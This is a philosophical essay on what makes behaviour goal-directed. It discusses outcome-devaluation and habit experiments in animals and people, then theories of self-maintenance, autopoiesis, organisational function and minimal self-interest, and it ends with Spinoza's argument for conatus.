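Psychologists do this with a procedure called outcome devaluation. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. The foods were sugar pellets and grain pellets, according to Perez and Dickinson (2019) in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*. The experimenters then removed the lever and repeatedly made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until they refused it. For one group this was the food they had earned by pressing, and for the other it was the free food.

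When the lever came back, pressing it produced nothing. Rats averse to the earned food pressed less than rats averse to the free food. Further tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

The drop in pressing makes sense if the rat had learned that pressing produces this particular food, and if its behavior depends on how it now values that food. If each pellet had only strengthened a connection between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, spoiling the pellets later, with no lever present, should not have affected that connection, because it holds no information about what followed the press. General sickness cannot explain the result, because both groups had been ill.

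The absence of food during the test also matters. If pressing had still produced the spoiled pellets, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now had nasty results. This might have weakened the connection between lever and movement even in an animal that had never stored any memory of what pressing produced.

Perez and Dickinson describe the rat as acting on a belief that pressing causes the pellet and a desire for the pellet. Okasha sets out two criteria for goal-directed action that Dickinson proposed on this basis. The action must be sensitive both to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal and to the causal relation between action and outcome. For example, if an experimenter makes the food depend on a different action, the animal must be able to learn this. Okasha finds the causal criterion too demanding. He thinks an animal might act on something like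 a belief and a desire without being able to reason about what would happen if it did one thing or another.

As described earlier, the bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense* stops following an attractant that it can no longer metabolise, but still follows others. This resembles the rats' result, since both organisms stop pursuing something that no longer does them any good. But the chemical is present during the bacterial experiment, so the cell may simply be reacting to the chemical's effect on it, or lack of effect. The rat has no pellet in front of it and has never pressed the lever and received a pellet that disgusted it. It has to combine two things it learned separately, and nothing in the bacterial experiment requires the cell to do that.

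Making rats ill or less hungry does not always make them work less for a reward right away. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) describes earlier experiments in which thirsty rats pressed a lever for sucrose in a single session and then received an injection that made them ill. Only the rats that tasted sucrose again before the test pressed less. *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues) reports a similar result for hunger. Making rats less hungry had no detectable effect on their lever pressing in a test without food unless they had already eaten the pellets when less hungry.

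The psychologist Robert Rescorla found that rats worked less for a food after a single bout of illness, even without tasting it again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on how close an action was to the reward. They taught 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, and rewarded the sequence with sucrose in one session. Half the rats received an injection that made them ill immediately afterwards, and half received it six hours later, too late to associate the illness with the sucrose. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the final action less often than the others, but performed the earlier one just as often. In a second experiment, another taste of sucrose reduced the earlier action and left the final one unchanged. It seems that a food's new value can directly affect the last step before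 eating, but affects earlier steps only after the rat has tasted the food again.

### What repetition does

After enough practice, an animal may keep working for food that it would refuse to eat. Researchers call this a habit, meaning that the surroundings trigger the action regardless of how much the animal now values the outcome.

Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, produced the change in 27 mice that pressed a lever for a chocolate or vanilla drink. In the last stage of training, a press earned a drink only after an interval that averaged 30 seconds. Some mice spent two days on this schedule and others seven. Before each test, the mice could drink one of the flavours freely for 45 minutes. They then had the lever for ten minutes, but pressing it earned no reward. The mice that had spent two days on the schedule pressed much less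 after filling up on the flavour they had worked for than after filling up on the other (p < 0.0001). The mice that had spent seven days on it showed no detectable difference (p = 0.63).

In another test, the drink arrived every 20 seconds unless the mouse pressed, which restarted the timer. The overtrained mice pressed more than the others and so got fewer drinks. When Manusky and colleagues suppressed activity in the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in habits, overtrained mice again responded to changes in the outcome.

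The number of repetitions only partly explains why a behavior becomes a habit. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, notes that rats free to press a lever throughout a long session can form a habit after about 360 pairings of response and food. In his laboratory, rats that could earn food only during a 30-second tone still pressed less once the food was devalued, even after about 1,054 pairings. Food came in only about half of those tones. Rats that could earn it in every tone formed a habit after the same total number of pairings. Bouton suggests that animals stop attending to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable. This fits less well with the finding that when the signal was the insertion of the lever itself, habits formed whether or not the reward was predictable.

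The relation between effort and reward may also matter. According to Perez and Dickinson, early attempts to show devaluation in rats that pressed freely all failed, and all used interval schedules, on which food becomes available only after some time has passed. Let *B* and *Y* be the numbers of presses and pellets per minute. If each press has a fixed chance *n* of producing a pellet, then Y = nB. For interval schedules, a widely accepted formula is Y = B/(tB + a), where *t* is the average interval and *a* depends on the conditions of the experiment.

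Suppose n is 0.1, t is half a minute and a is 1. Doubling the rate from 20 to 40 presses a minute then raises the yield from 2 pellets a minute to 4 on the fixed-chance schedule, but only from 1.82 to 1.90 on the interval schedule. A rat on the interval schedule therefore gets little evidence that pressing faster makes a difference. In a 1983 experiment that matched the chance of reward per press between the two schedules, devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats trained with a fixed chance.

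Some actions seem not to become habits even after long training. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats earned alcohol according to how many times they pressed a lever. After at least 100 sessions, they still pressed less if they had just drunk alcohol than if they had just drunk sucrose, although how this changed over time varied between rats.

Bouton also argues that habits suppress knowledge of the outcome without erasing it, since unexpected rewards or a change of surroundings can make an old habit goal-directed again. He contrasts this with Perez and Dickinson's model, which he reads as implying that the capacity for goal-directed action is lost. If Bouton is right, an animal that ignores devaluation may still know the outcome, because the test shows only what is controlling the action at the time.

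### Unconscious goals in people

People can say what they are trying to do, so it should be possible to find out whether they ever pursue goals they cannot report. In 2001 the psychologist John Bargh and colleagues published experiments that seemed to show that they do. In one experiment, participants first solved a word-search puzzle, which for some included words related to achievement, such as "strive" and "succeed". These participants found more words in later puzzles than participants whose first puzzle had contained neutral words. Bargh and colleagues concluded that the achievement words had activated a goal of performing well without the participants' knowledge.

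When other psychologists later repeated experiments of this kind, several found no effect. Research on such incidental influences, known as social priming, became one of the best-known examples of psychology's trouble with replication. The failed replications are good reason to doubt the original findings, but they do not show that people never pursue goals unconsciously.

Even a successful replication would not have shown that people can pursue a goal without being aware of it. The experimenters had asked the participants to find words, and the participants knew they were trying to do so. They were supposedly unaware only that an earlier puzzle had made them try harder. A person can be fully aware of a goal without knowing what caused her to adopt it or to pursue it with more energy.

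Habits would be a different case, because no represented outcome controls a habitual action, whereas someone who pursues a goal unconsciously represents an outcome but cannot report it. Tricomi and colleagues seemed to turn a laboratory task into a habit through practice alone. Participants pressed keys for two snacks, M&Ms and Fritos, and then ate one of them until they no longer wanted it. After one day of training they pressed less for that snack, but after three days they kept pressing for it. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to induce habits experimentally, including attempts to replicate this result.

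In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected that some people who keep pressing for a snack when full still want it, because they may plan to eat it later or believe that collecting more will count as doing well. They therefore used money instead, and devalued one of two outcomes by telling participants that it would now lose them money. Of the 107 people they analysed, 55 had one day of training and 52 had three. Both groups pressed much less for the devalued outcome, and the size of the drop did not differ significantly between them.

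Vázquez-Millán and colleagues grouped participants by how much they had adjusted. The more sensitive cluster included 40 of the 52 participants in the longer training group and 31 of the 55 in the shorter one. If practice had made the task a habit, the longer training group should have been less sensitive. Participants who adjusted least also tended to rate the devalued outcome more highly, which suggests that some had misunderstood the instructions. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* found no sign of habits in three preregistered experiments either. Its participants learned that pressing a key made a reward more likely. When this relation was reversed, those with three days of extra training reduced their key pressing as much as those with less training.

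People still have habits, despite these results. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues cite work in which the same participants gave habitual responses when forced to answer quickly and goal-directed ones when they had more time. They think people can usually override a habit if given enough time. The human experiments also illustrate the difference between a represented outcome and a reportable one. The rats changed their behaviour only after being made ill, but a written warning was enough for most of the students, because they could combine their goal with anything they could read and understand.

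### How far ahead a system looks

The six grades sort systems by the kind of grasp they have of a goal. Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, propose sorting systems by "temporal depth", roughly how far into the future a system's internal model reaches. Their proposal uses the free energy principle, a mathematical framework that describes systems as if they constantly reduce the mismatch between what they expect and what they sense.

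The free energy that a system reduces can be written as F = −ln P(o) + D. P(o) is the probability that the system's model assigns to what it observes, so the first term, called surprisal, is large when the observation is unlikely. D measures how far the system's guess about the hidden causes of the observation is from the best guess the model allows. Since D is never negative, F is never smaller than the surprisal.

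Suppose a woman sees more steam rising from her tea than she expected. Her model gave that much steam a probability of 0.2, and it implies a 90% chance that the tea is scalding, given the steam. If her own estimate is still 50%, D is 0.51 and F is 1.61 + 0.51 = 2.12. Changing her estimate to 90% reduces D to zero and F to 1.61. Revising her estimate again can't reduce F any further, so she can then reduce it only by changing what she observes, for example by adding milk.

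Beni and Friston hold that many systems can be described as reducing F from moment to moment, including the cooling cup of tea and natural selection as it adapts a species to its surroundings. The woman also has a model of what her possible actions would lead to. She can compare actions by their expected free energy, which is an action's expected cost minus the information she expects to gain from it. If gulping the tea has an expected cost of 2, sipping it has an expected cost of 0.5, and she expects to gain 0.4 in information from either, their expected free energies are 1.6 and 0.1, so she sips. Beni and Friston reserve advanced goal-directedness for systems that plan like this. They say the cooling tea has a goal in a basic sense, but it does not anticipate consequences.

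This gives a principled reason to treat the tea drinker differently from the tea. It is much less clear how to tell which systems have a deep model and which can only be described as if they had one. Beni and Friston themselves warn against reading features of such models as literal parts of the systems they describe. The rule a *Portia* spider follows on a detour doesn't require a model that reaches to the end of the route, although the detour looks like the product of one.

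Outcome devaluation is one way to check whether an animal's action depends on a model of its outcome. If a rat presses a lever less because it now dislikes the pellets, it must have some model linking the press to the pellet. A few weeks later, the same rat may press from habit, which doesn't require using such a model. Temporal depth therefore seems to be a property of particular actions at particular times, at least in animals, and a single figure for a whole organism could be misleading.

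### Whether a represented goal is a felt one

It is easy to move from the rat's behaviour to its feelings. The reasoning might go like this:

1. The rat presses less after its food has been spoiled because it represents the food as the outcome of pressing and now gives that outcome a lower value.
2. Any animal that represents an outcome and gives it a value feels a want for it, or an aversion to it.
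3. So the rat felt a want for the food before, and feels an aversion to it now.

The experiments support the first premise. They do not test the second, because "value" in the explanation means only whatever changed when the food was paired with illness and now controls the pressing. That could be a feeling or an unfelt signal with the same effect on behaviour. If a person can plan to renew a passport without any feeling about it, that is a reason to doubt the second premise.

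The experiments on tasting do not establish that rats feel disgust. Perhaps a rat has to taste sucrose again before it cuts back on an earlier step because it has to discover how disgusting the sucrose now is, and disgust is a feeling. On the account that Balleine and colleagues favour, the second taste produces "aversive feedback", from which the rat learns the new value. But the experimenters controlled only contact with sucrose, and the rat could also have learned the new value from a bodily reaction that its brain registered without any experience of disgust. Rats may well feel disgust, and their likeness to us in anatomy and behaviour is a reason to think so, but that reason does not depend on devaluation tests.

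Beni and Friston come closer to linking planning with feeling when they say that one might argue that temporal depth is necessary for sentience. Even if it is necessary, it might not be sufficient, so a system could plan far ahead and feel nothing. A newborn with colic is also an awkward case for the claim that temporal depth is necessary, because the newborn seems to suffer a great deal and this probably doesn't depend on comparing possible futures.

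Failing a devaluation test is also poor evidence that an animal feels nothing. A smoker may light a cigarette out of habit and also crave it. An overtrained mouse may feel thirsty while it presses, even if the drink's current value to it does not affect how often it presses. Theories of welfare differ on the separate question of whether getting what it wants could be good for an animal that does not feel the want.

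## Self-maintenance and having a goal of one's own

A thermostat and a bacterium can both reach a goal without wanting it. Yet it seems natural to say that the bacterium's goal is its own, and much less natural to say this of the thermostat's. The fact that somebody designed the thermostat cannot fully explain the difference. If chemists assembled a working copy of *E. coli* from bottled ingredients, it would feed and divide like any other, and it would be odd to say that its search for food was the chemists' search. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, see no contradiction in an artificial system having goals of its own, provided that the designer only sets up the right conditions and the system then builds itself. If the designer fixes its organisation from outside, they argue, its goals remain the designer's.

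A better explanation is what happens when each system fails. If a thermostat misreads the temperature, the room gets cold but the thermostat is undamaged. Its owner may throw it away, but only because the owner wanted a warm room. If a bacterium stops taking in food, it eventually falls apart, whatever anyone else wants. The lifeless planet with integral feedback is like the thermostat, because it would still exist if its temperature drifted.

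*Self-Concern Across Scales* (Sims 2022) takes up the question "Whose goals?", which Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio asked about artificial agents. Sims imagines an agent that recognises threatening dogs 99% of the time but does nothing to avoid being damaged by one. Its designers care about recognising dogs, and the agent could do this while heading for its own destruction. Sims uses "self-concern" for a system's tendency to bring about states that let it keep maintaining itself. This does not require self-awareness, or any beliefs or desires about oneself. An old woman's self-concern can decline as her organs gradually stop correcting their own faults, even though she cares as much as ever about staying alive.

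However, a system can depend on its own success without having a goal of its own. A spacecraft's heater may run on the same battery that it keeps from freezing. If the heater fails, the battery freezes and the heater can never start again, but few people would say that keeping the battery warm is the heater's own goal. One difference between the heater and a bacterium is that the bacterium makes the parts it depends on.

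### Autopoiesis

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis", which means self-production, for the organisation of living things. Their model was the single cell. Reactions inside the cell produce the molecules that form its membrane. The membrane keeps the reacting substances together, so the reactions can continue and replace the membrane as it wears out. Almost all of the cell's material changes over time, but the network of processes stays the same and keeps the cell separate from its surroundings.

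Di Paolo and Iizuka define a broader class of autonomous systems by two main conditions, operational closure and precariousness. Operational closure means that each process in the system depends on at least one other process in the system, though it may also need things from outside, such as food. Precariousness means that each process would tend to run down without the rest of the network, even if the physical conditions were otherwise the same. The heater and the battery arguably meet both conditions, because each would stop without the other, although neither made the other. Di Paolo and Iizuka say that their definition may need refining to capture what is special about physical self-construction.

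Maturana and Varela at first denied that an autopoietic system has the goal of staying in existence. As García-Valdecasas (2021) recounts in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, they called living systems purposeless machines and held that purposes belong only to an observer's descriptions. Varela later changed his mind, and in a 2002 article with Andreas Weber he argued that life is intrinsically purposive. The definition of autopoiesis does not settle which view is right, because it covers only processes and what they produce. Someone can accept the definition and still ask why a cell's survival is its goal and not just one of its effects.

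### Closure and the organisational account of function

The philosophers Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio describe self-maintenance in terms of constraints. A constraint channels a process without being used up by it in the short term, as an artery channels blood. Over months and years the artery wears, and other processes have to repair it. A system has organisational closure when its constraints maintain one another in this way. For example, the heart pumps blood through the arteries, and the blood carries nutrients that the body uses to repair both the arteries and the heart, so the heart exists today partly because it has been pumping.

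*An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) defines functions in terms of closure. On this organisational account, a part's function is its contribution to maintaining a system that also maintains the part. On the selected-effect account, by contrast, hearts have the function of pumping because natural selection preserved them for it. The two accounts usually assign the same functions, but they would differ on the copy of *E. coli* at the moment the chemists finished it. The copy would have no ancestors, so on the selected-effect account its parts would not yet have functions, at least not through natural selection. On the organisational account, its parts would have functions as soon as they were maintaining one another.

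The organisational account also provides a standard by which a part can fail. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, explain that the liver and lungs "presuppose" the heart's pumping, in the sense that they can keep going only if the heart pumps at a suitable rate. A heart that beats too slowly falls short of what the rest of the body needs, and we can explain why without mentioning a designer or user.

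Some parts do not fit this pattern easily. A bee's sting does nothing to preserve itself, and a worker honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies. *Against Organizational Functions* (Garson, 2017) reports that some defenders of the account reply that the self-maintaining system in such cases includes a lineage of organisms. On this view the sting still has a function, but it is less clear that the goal it serves is the individual bee's own.

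### Adaptivity

Suppose a cell dies if its energy store falls below 10 units. One such cell has 80 units, and another has 12 and is losing more. Both are autopoietic because both are producing themselves. By that definition, a system either continues producing itself or does not, so the second cell is no worse off than the first.

Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, tries to fill this gap with the idea of adaptivity. An adaptive system can register whether it is moving towards or away from the limits of what it can survive, and can act to turn back. Whether its 12 units were falling or rising would make a difference to an adaptive cell, because it would respond differently in each case.

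Real bacteria do something like this. When *E. coli* passes suddenly from salty water into fresh, water rushes in and stretches its membrane. As the tension in the membrane nears the level that would burst the cell, channels open and let dissolved molecules out, which lowers the pressure. The channels respond to the tension, which is a good measure of how close the cell is to bursting.

Chemotaxis in *E. coli* is a weaker example. The bacterium's main receptors respond to chemicals around the cell and not to how well fed the cell is, which helps explain why it swims towards some chemicals it cannot use. *Azospirillum brasilense* comes closer to monitoring its own condition, because it stops following a chemical when it can no longer metabolise it. An organism can be adaptive in some respects and not in others.

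Monitoring, though, probably does not make one state worse than another. Carbon monoxide reduces the amount of oxygen that a person's blood can carry, but the sensors that control breathing hardly respond to the change. Someone asleep in a room with a faulty boiler may get steadily worse off and die without gasping for air, because her body does not detect the danger. Di Paolo could reasonably reply that she is an adaptive being in general, and that only such beings can be better or worse off at all. But how badly off she is still seems to depend on how near she is to death, not on what her body detects. Adaptivity makes avoiding breakdown something the system does, rather than something that merely happens to it. This supports the idea that the goal is the system's own more than it supports any conclusion about what is good for the system.

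### A minimal self-interest

The philosopher Mark Bickhard defines function so broadly that even very simple systems can have it. On his view, anything that helps to maintain a system far from equilibrium is functional for that system. Vehkavaara (2003), in *Natural self-interest, interactive representation, and the emergence of objects and Umwelt*, draws the conclusion that every self-maintaining system of this kind has "a minimal natural self-interest" in keeping itself going. The reasoning runs roughly as follows:

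1. A system far from equilibrium will fall apart unless something maintains it.
2. A self-maintaining system is maintained at least partly by its own activity.
3. So whether such a system lasts depends on whether its own activity succeeds.
4. So the system has an interest in that success.

Vehkavaara's account of self-interest does not cover a stone, because a stone lasts without doing anything. It also excludes a system that outside forces maintain entirely, since nothing the system does affects whether it lasts. Vehkavaara holds that self-interest need not be conscious, or even represented anywhere in the system. Self-interest is also relative to a particular system, so what serves a tapeworm's self-interest may be bad for its host.

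The difficulty lies in moving from the third step to the fourth. If "interest" means only that the system's existence depends on its own activity, the fourth step follows but adds nothing to the third. If it means that continuing to exist is good for the system, the argument needs a further premise linking function to interest, and that premise has to be defended. Vehkavaara hopes to show how an "ought" can be defined in terms of an "is", but the facts about maintenance alone do not seem to be enough.

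### The flame, the hurricane and the bacterium

A candle flame meets Vehkavaara's condition, and so does a hurricane, whose winds draw heat and moisture from the sea, which in turn drive the winds. The more demanding accounts give different results:

| System | Keeps itself going? | Do distinct parts maintain one another? | Does it regulate its distance from breakdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Yes | No | No |
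| Hurricane | Yes | Disputable | No |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes, in some respects |

As Garson explains, Mossio and colleagues accept that flames and hurricanes maintain themselves but deny that their parts have functions. They require a system to be organisationally differentiated, meaning that its parts make different contributions to maintaining the whole. This seems to exclude the flame. The hurricane is harder to exclude, because air flowing in near the sea picks up moisture while air flowing out at the top makes room for more to rise. These seem to be stages of a single circulation rather than separate structures that the storm builds and repairs, but relying on that distinction makes the boundary less sharp than one might hope. García-Valdecasas notes that Mossio and Leonardo Bich have been willing, somewhat reluctantly, to consider that such systems might determine themselves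 too.

Vehkavaara also notes that only some systems can switch between several ways of maintaining themselves. *E. coli* given both glucose and lactose usually consumes the glucose first, then makes the enzymes it needs to use the lactose. A candle flame that reaches the curtains will burn them as well as the wax, but nothing in the flame has to change for it to do so. Vehkavaara thinks that a minimal kind of representation begins with appropriate switching, but that minimal self-interest doesn't require it. The flame therefore still has self-interest on this view, and anyone who finds that absurd has to reject the view or make its requirements for self-interest stricter.

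### Scrambling what a system knows

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) offer a way to measure one of these differences. A system's state may be correlated with its surroundings, as a bird's memory is correlated with the places where it has hidden food. They propose scrambling these correlations while leaving everything else unchanged, then measuring how much worse the system becomes at staying in existence.

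Their measure of existence is called viability, and they usually define it as the negative of the system's entropy at a later time. Entropy is low when a system is likely to be in one of a few states and high when it could be in any of a great many. There are few ways to arrange atoms into a living bacterium and vastly more ways to arrange them into something dead, so a system with high entropy is unlikely to be alive. The value of the information is

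ΔV = V(actual) − V(scrambled).

Here is a small example with invented numbers. A cell starts halfway between two patches, one of which contains food. Each is equally likely to be the right one, and the cell's internal state matches the correct side, which amounts to one bit of information. If the cell swims to the food, it has a 90% chance of being alive an hour later. If it swims the other way, it has a 10% chance. Suppose also that a living cell is equally likely to be in any of 4 states and a dead one in any of 1,024. If *p* is the chance that the cell is alive, its entropy in bits is

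S = h(p) + 2p + 10(1 − p),

where h(p) is the uncertainty about whether it is alive at all. Scrambling makes the cell's internal state match the correct side only half the time, so its chance of survival falls to 50%.

| | Chance of being alive | Entropy | Viability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information intact | 0.9 | 3.27 | −3.27 |
| Information scrambled | 0.5 | 7.00 | −7.00 |

The single bit therefore adds 3.73 bits of viability. Now suppose that the cell's state also carries three bits about the colour of the light, and that scrambling them would not affect its survival. Only one of its four bits then matters. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call the part that matters semantic information. In their simulation, an agent begins in the middle of five locations and knows which one contains food. This is about 2.32 bits of information, but only 1.37 bits are semantic, because the agent can immediately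 eat food in any of the three nearest locations and doesn't need to tell them apart.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert argue that rocks would score very low, because swapping them between fields hardly affects how many turn to dust within a year. Hurricanes would also score low over an hour if they were swapped between places with similarly warm seas and cool air. Birds placed in random surroundings could not find the food they had hidden, so more would die. A bacterium collects much of its information as it swims, so for such cases Kolchinsky and Wolpert scramble the flow of information from the surroundings instead of the correlations at the start. The information can also have a negative value, as it would for a mutant that sensed food and swam away from it.

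This test also distinguishes the bacterium from the thermostat. Scrambling the link between a thermostat and the room's temperature would make the room too hot or too cold, but the thermostat would last about as long as before. Its temperature readings are useful mainly to the people in the room.

The main weakness is that the scientist chooses what counts as viability, as Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge. They reply that their measure can be applied to any physical system, and that staying in existence is almost always necessary for achieving anything else. It might also be possible to derive the right measure from the system's own dynamics. But a worker bee that detects a bear at the hive and stings it may die, so this information could have a negative value for her survival, though it could be valuable if the system is the colony. The scientist also chooses the system's boundaries and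 the period of time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest choosing whichever boundaries and period make the measure largest, which would at least be less arbitrary. Even so, the result would show how much a system uses information to stay in existence, not that it is trying to stay in existence.

### What a particular goal requires

A liver helps to maintain the body, but it does not pursue anything the way someone looking for a drink does. Barandiaran and Rama try to define goal-directed behaviour. They deny that a goal can simply be an attractor, a state that a system tends to enter and stay in. If it were, any state the system ended up in would count as its goal, so it could never fail, and the ultimate goal of every living thing would be death. Heylighen's requirement that a goal be far from equilibrium would exclude death, but it would not solve the problem of failure.

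Their own requirements cover the behaviour from start to finish. It must be directed at the goal from the start. Someone who finds a 50-euro note on a walk was not walking in order to get it, though she does bend down in order to pick it up. While acting, the agent must be able to correct for disturbances and to try another method if the first is blocked. Finally, the outcome must affect what the agent does next. After success, it should move on to something else. After failure, it should adjust its method, try a different one or give up in favour of another goal that makes sense given its wider aims.

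Barandiaran and Rama illustrate this with a guest at a party who wants ginger ale. He finds none in the fridge or the pantry, so he tries a shop and then a café. He would still have been acting for a goal if he had found a bottle in the fridge, because the requirements concern what he would have done if things had gone differently. Blind repetition, such as checking a locked door again and again when nothing has changed, does not count as acting for a goal.

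A sophisticated robot could pass many of these tests, but Barandiaran and Rama think that if it merely stops when its task is complete, it may still be indifferent to success. In their view, a goal is the agent's own only if it belongs to a network of goals that ultimately maintains the agent. They hold that habits strengthen themselves through use and support one another, so an animal or a person maintains a whole way of behaving as well as a body. The guest does not need ginger ale to survive, but drinking it is part of how he lives and sees himself. The same account can cover goals that endanger the body, such as a mountaineer's, which would be hard to explain by survival alone.

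It also allows for mistakes without appealing to evolution. In an experiment devised by Jean Piaget, an adult repeatedly hides a toy in place A and lets an infant find it, then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, infants between about 8 and 12 months old often reach for A again. Barandiaran and Rama explain this as a failure to coordinate the infant's established pattern of reaching with the goal of getting the toy.

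A bacterium satisfies these requirements only in part. It can correct its course when knocked aside, but it is much less clear that it responds to a failed search for food by trying a different method. This is not surprising, since Barandiaran and Rama have animals with nervous systems in mind. On their view, a bacterium could have the general end of maintaining itself without pursuing particular goals the way an infant does.

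### Autocatalysis and the missing beneficiary

García-Valdecasas argues that theories of self-production include too much. Suppose molecule A speeds up the production of B, B speeds up that of C, and C speeds up that of A. The processes depend on one another and produce more of the same molecules, so the set looks self-producing. But it is hard to say what would benefit. The new molecules of A are not the old ones, and the type "A" is an abstraction, which cannot be better or worse off.

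Maturana and Varela excluded such sets because the sets do not make their own boundary. García-Valdecasas finds this arbitrary, since Varela had insisted that a living system's organisation matters and not its materials. The exclusion seems easier to defend than he allows. In a test tube, the glass keeps the molecules close enough to react, but in the open sea they would drift apart and the cycle would stop. A cell produces a membrane that keeps its molecules together, so the boundary is part of how the cell maintains itself and not just a piece of material. Di Paolo and Iizuka take a similar position. They accept that autocatalytic cycles are operationally closed, but they think that a physical unity that builds itself provides a basis for agency that these cycles lack.

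This reply explains why a cell maintains itself more fully than the chemical cycle does, but it does not answer García-Valdecasas's deeper complaint that no beneficiary has been identified. He argues that the organisational account provides only conditional explanations, which show that one thing is necessary for another. The heart is necessary for the circulation of blood, but it is also necessary for heart attacks, which are not its function. Mossio and colleagues can answer that heart attacks do not help to maintain the body. But one can still ask why maintaining the body should be the standard, when hearts also contribute to ageing and death. García-Valdecasas thinks that the answer must refer to the good of the organism, which the organisational account assumes without explaining.

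García-Valdecasas prefers a theory by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. He says that processes such as flames and whirlpools tend to undermine themselves by using up the energy differences that sustain them as fast as they can. Deacon imagines a set of molecules that catalyse one another's production and also produce the pieces of a shell like a virus's. The shell closes around the molecules and stops the reactions before the raw materials run out. If the shell breaks open where materials are available, the reactions start again and rebuild it. The reactions and the shell's assembly limit each other, and García-Valdecasas regards the whole that they preserve as the beneficiary.

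This is an interesting difference from a flame, but it does not cleanly separate living things from non-living ones, because bacteria in a sealed flask also multiply until they have used up their sugar. It is also unclear why remaining whole should be good for Deacon's shell and its contents. Calling the whole a beneficiary identifies what the processes preserve, but a sceptic could accept that they preserve it without agreeing that anything benefits.

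### Panic disorder

Garson's objection starts from an older case by the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which gas from a leaking hose in a laboratory knocks out every scientist who tries to mend it. The leak persists because it knocks people out, but nobody would say that knocking people out is its function. Schlosser, another defender of organisational functions, tried to exclude such cases by requiring a system to have several different ways of keeping itself going. Mossio and colleagues instead require it to have differentiated parts. Garson argues that panic disorder meets both requirements.

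If self-maintenance were enough for a goal of one's own, panic disorder would seem to have the goal of continuing, against the wishes of the person who has it. On the psychologist David Clark's theory, a panic attack begins when someone misinterprets a harmless sensation. For example, a woman feels light-headed in a yoga class and takes it as a sign of a heart attack. Frightened, she watches her body more closely, notices further sensations, and becomes more frightened. Afterwards she may remain alert to every flutter, which makes another attack more likely. She may also stop going to yoga, so she never learns that the posture was harmless. The vigilance, the false beliefs and the attacks help keep the disorder going in different ways. Yet clinicians generally describe it as a dysfunction, and Garson thinks it would be wrong to say that her vigilance has the function of producing more attacks.

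One might reply that functions depend on contributions to the whole organism, and panic disorder does not usually help people survive. Garson answers that this reply abandons the generality of the organisational account, whose defenders have suggested that even parts of ecosystems can have functions. Losing that generality is a real drawback, but it may be acceptable, especially to someone who cares more about which systems have goals than about functions in ecology.

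Barandiaran and Rama suggest another reply, though they do not discuss Garson's argument. They say that a single self-reinforcing habit is more like a parasite than a subject, because only a web of interdependent habits makes up an agent. A panic disorder is more than one habit, but it is still a small part of a person's life, and it depends on her body to build and repair the neurons involved. Garson could respond that tumours also depend on their hosts, and he accepts that their parts have functions. He attributes these functions to selection among cancer cells, some of which survive treatment and multiply. An organisational theorist could also accept that the parts of tumours have functions, but for a different reason: each cancer cell makes its own membrane and enzymes, whereas the panic disorder produces none of the cells it needs.

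This seems a good reply if a self-maintaining system must produce its own material parts. But those who count a web of habits as a self-maintaining system in its own right, as Barandiaran and Rama do, cannot use it. They would have to rely on the web's size and unity, and it is hard to say how large or unified it must be. Garson's example is therefore a reason to be cautious about concluding that any pattern that keeps itself going has goals of its own.

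### Owning a goal without benefiting from it

Self-maintenance can explain fairly clearly what it means for a bacterium's goal to be its own. The bacterium produces the parts that maintain it, regulates some of the conditions it needs to survive, and ceases to exist if it fails. We can describe all this without referring to the purposes of a designer or user, or assuming that the bacterium is aware of anything. Someone who thinks that a goal must be represented can still refuse to call the bacterium's survival a goal, but they can no longer say that this end comes from a designer or user, as a thermostat's does.

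Whether the bacterium benefits from reaching this goal is a different question. In the last days of a painful illness, a person's heart and lungs may still work to keep her alive, although a longer life would no longer be good for her. We can judge this by her feelings and wishes. A bacterium presumably has neither, so a defender of its interests must find another reason to think that survival is good for it, or argue that for something so simple, surviving and faring well are the same.

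## What "will" can mean without awareness

In everyday speech, someone with a strong will knows what she wants and keeps at it. Saying that a bacterium has a will to live because it keeps itself alive by its own activity goes well beyond that meaning. Some philosophers have used the word more broadly. Spinoza thought that everything strives to go on existing, and Schopenhauer found will even in a falling stone, whereas Kant found it only in beings that can reason. A will to live also differs from a will to thrive, since a thing can last for a long time without doing well.

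### Spinoza's argument for striving

Spinoza, in *Ethics — Part 3*, first published in 1677, argues that each thing strives to continue in its being. Philosophers often call this striving by his Latin word, *conatus*. He sets out the argument as numbered propositions with proofs, like a geometry textbook, and propositions 4 to 7 run roughly as follows:

4. Only an external cause can destroy a thing. A definition sets out what the thing is, so nothing in it could do away with the thing.
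5. Two things cannot belong to the same subject if one can destroy the other. Otherwise the subject would contain something able to destroy it, which proposition 4 rules out.
6. Each thing, in so far as it is in itself, strives to continue in its being. Particular things express the power of God, whom Spinoza identifies with Nature. They contain nothing that could destroy them, and they are opposed to whatever could.
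7. This striving is nothing but the thing's actual essence, since its only power is what follows from its nature.

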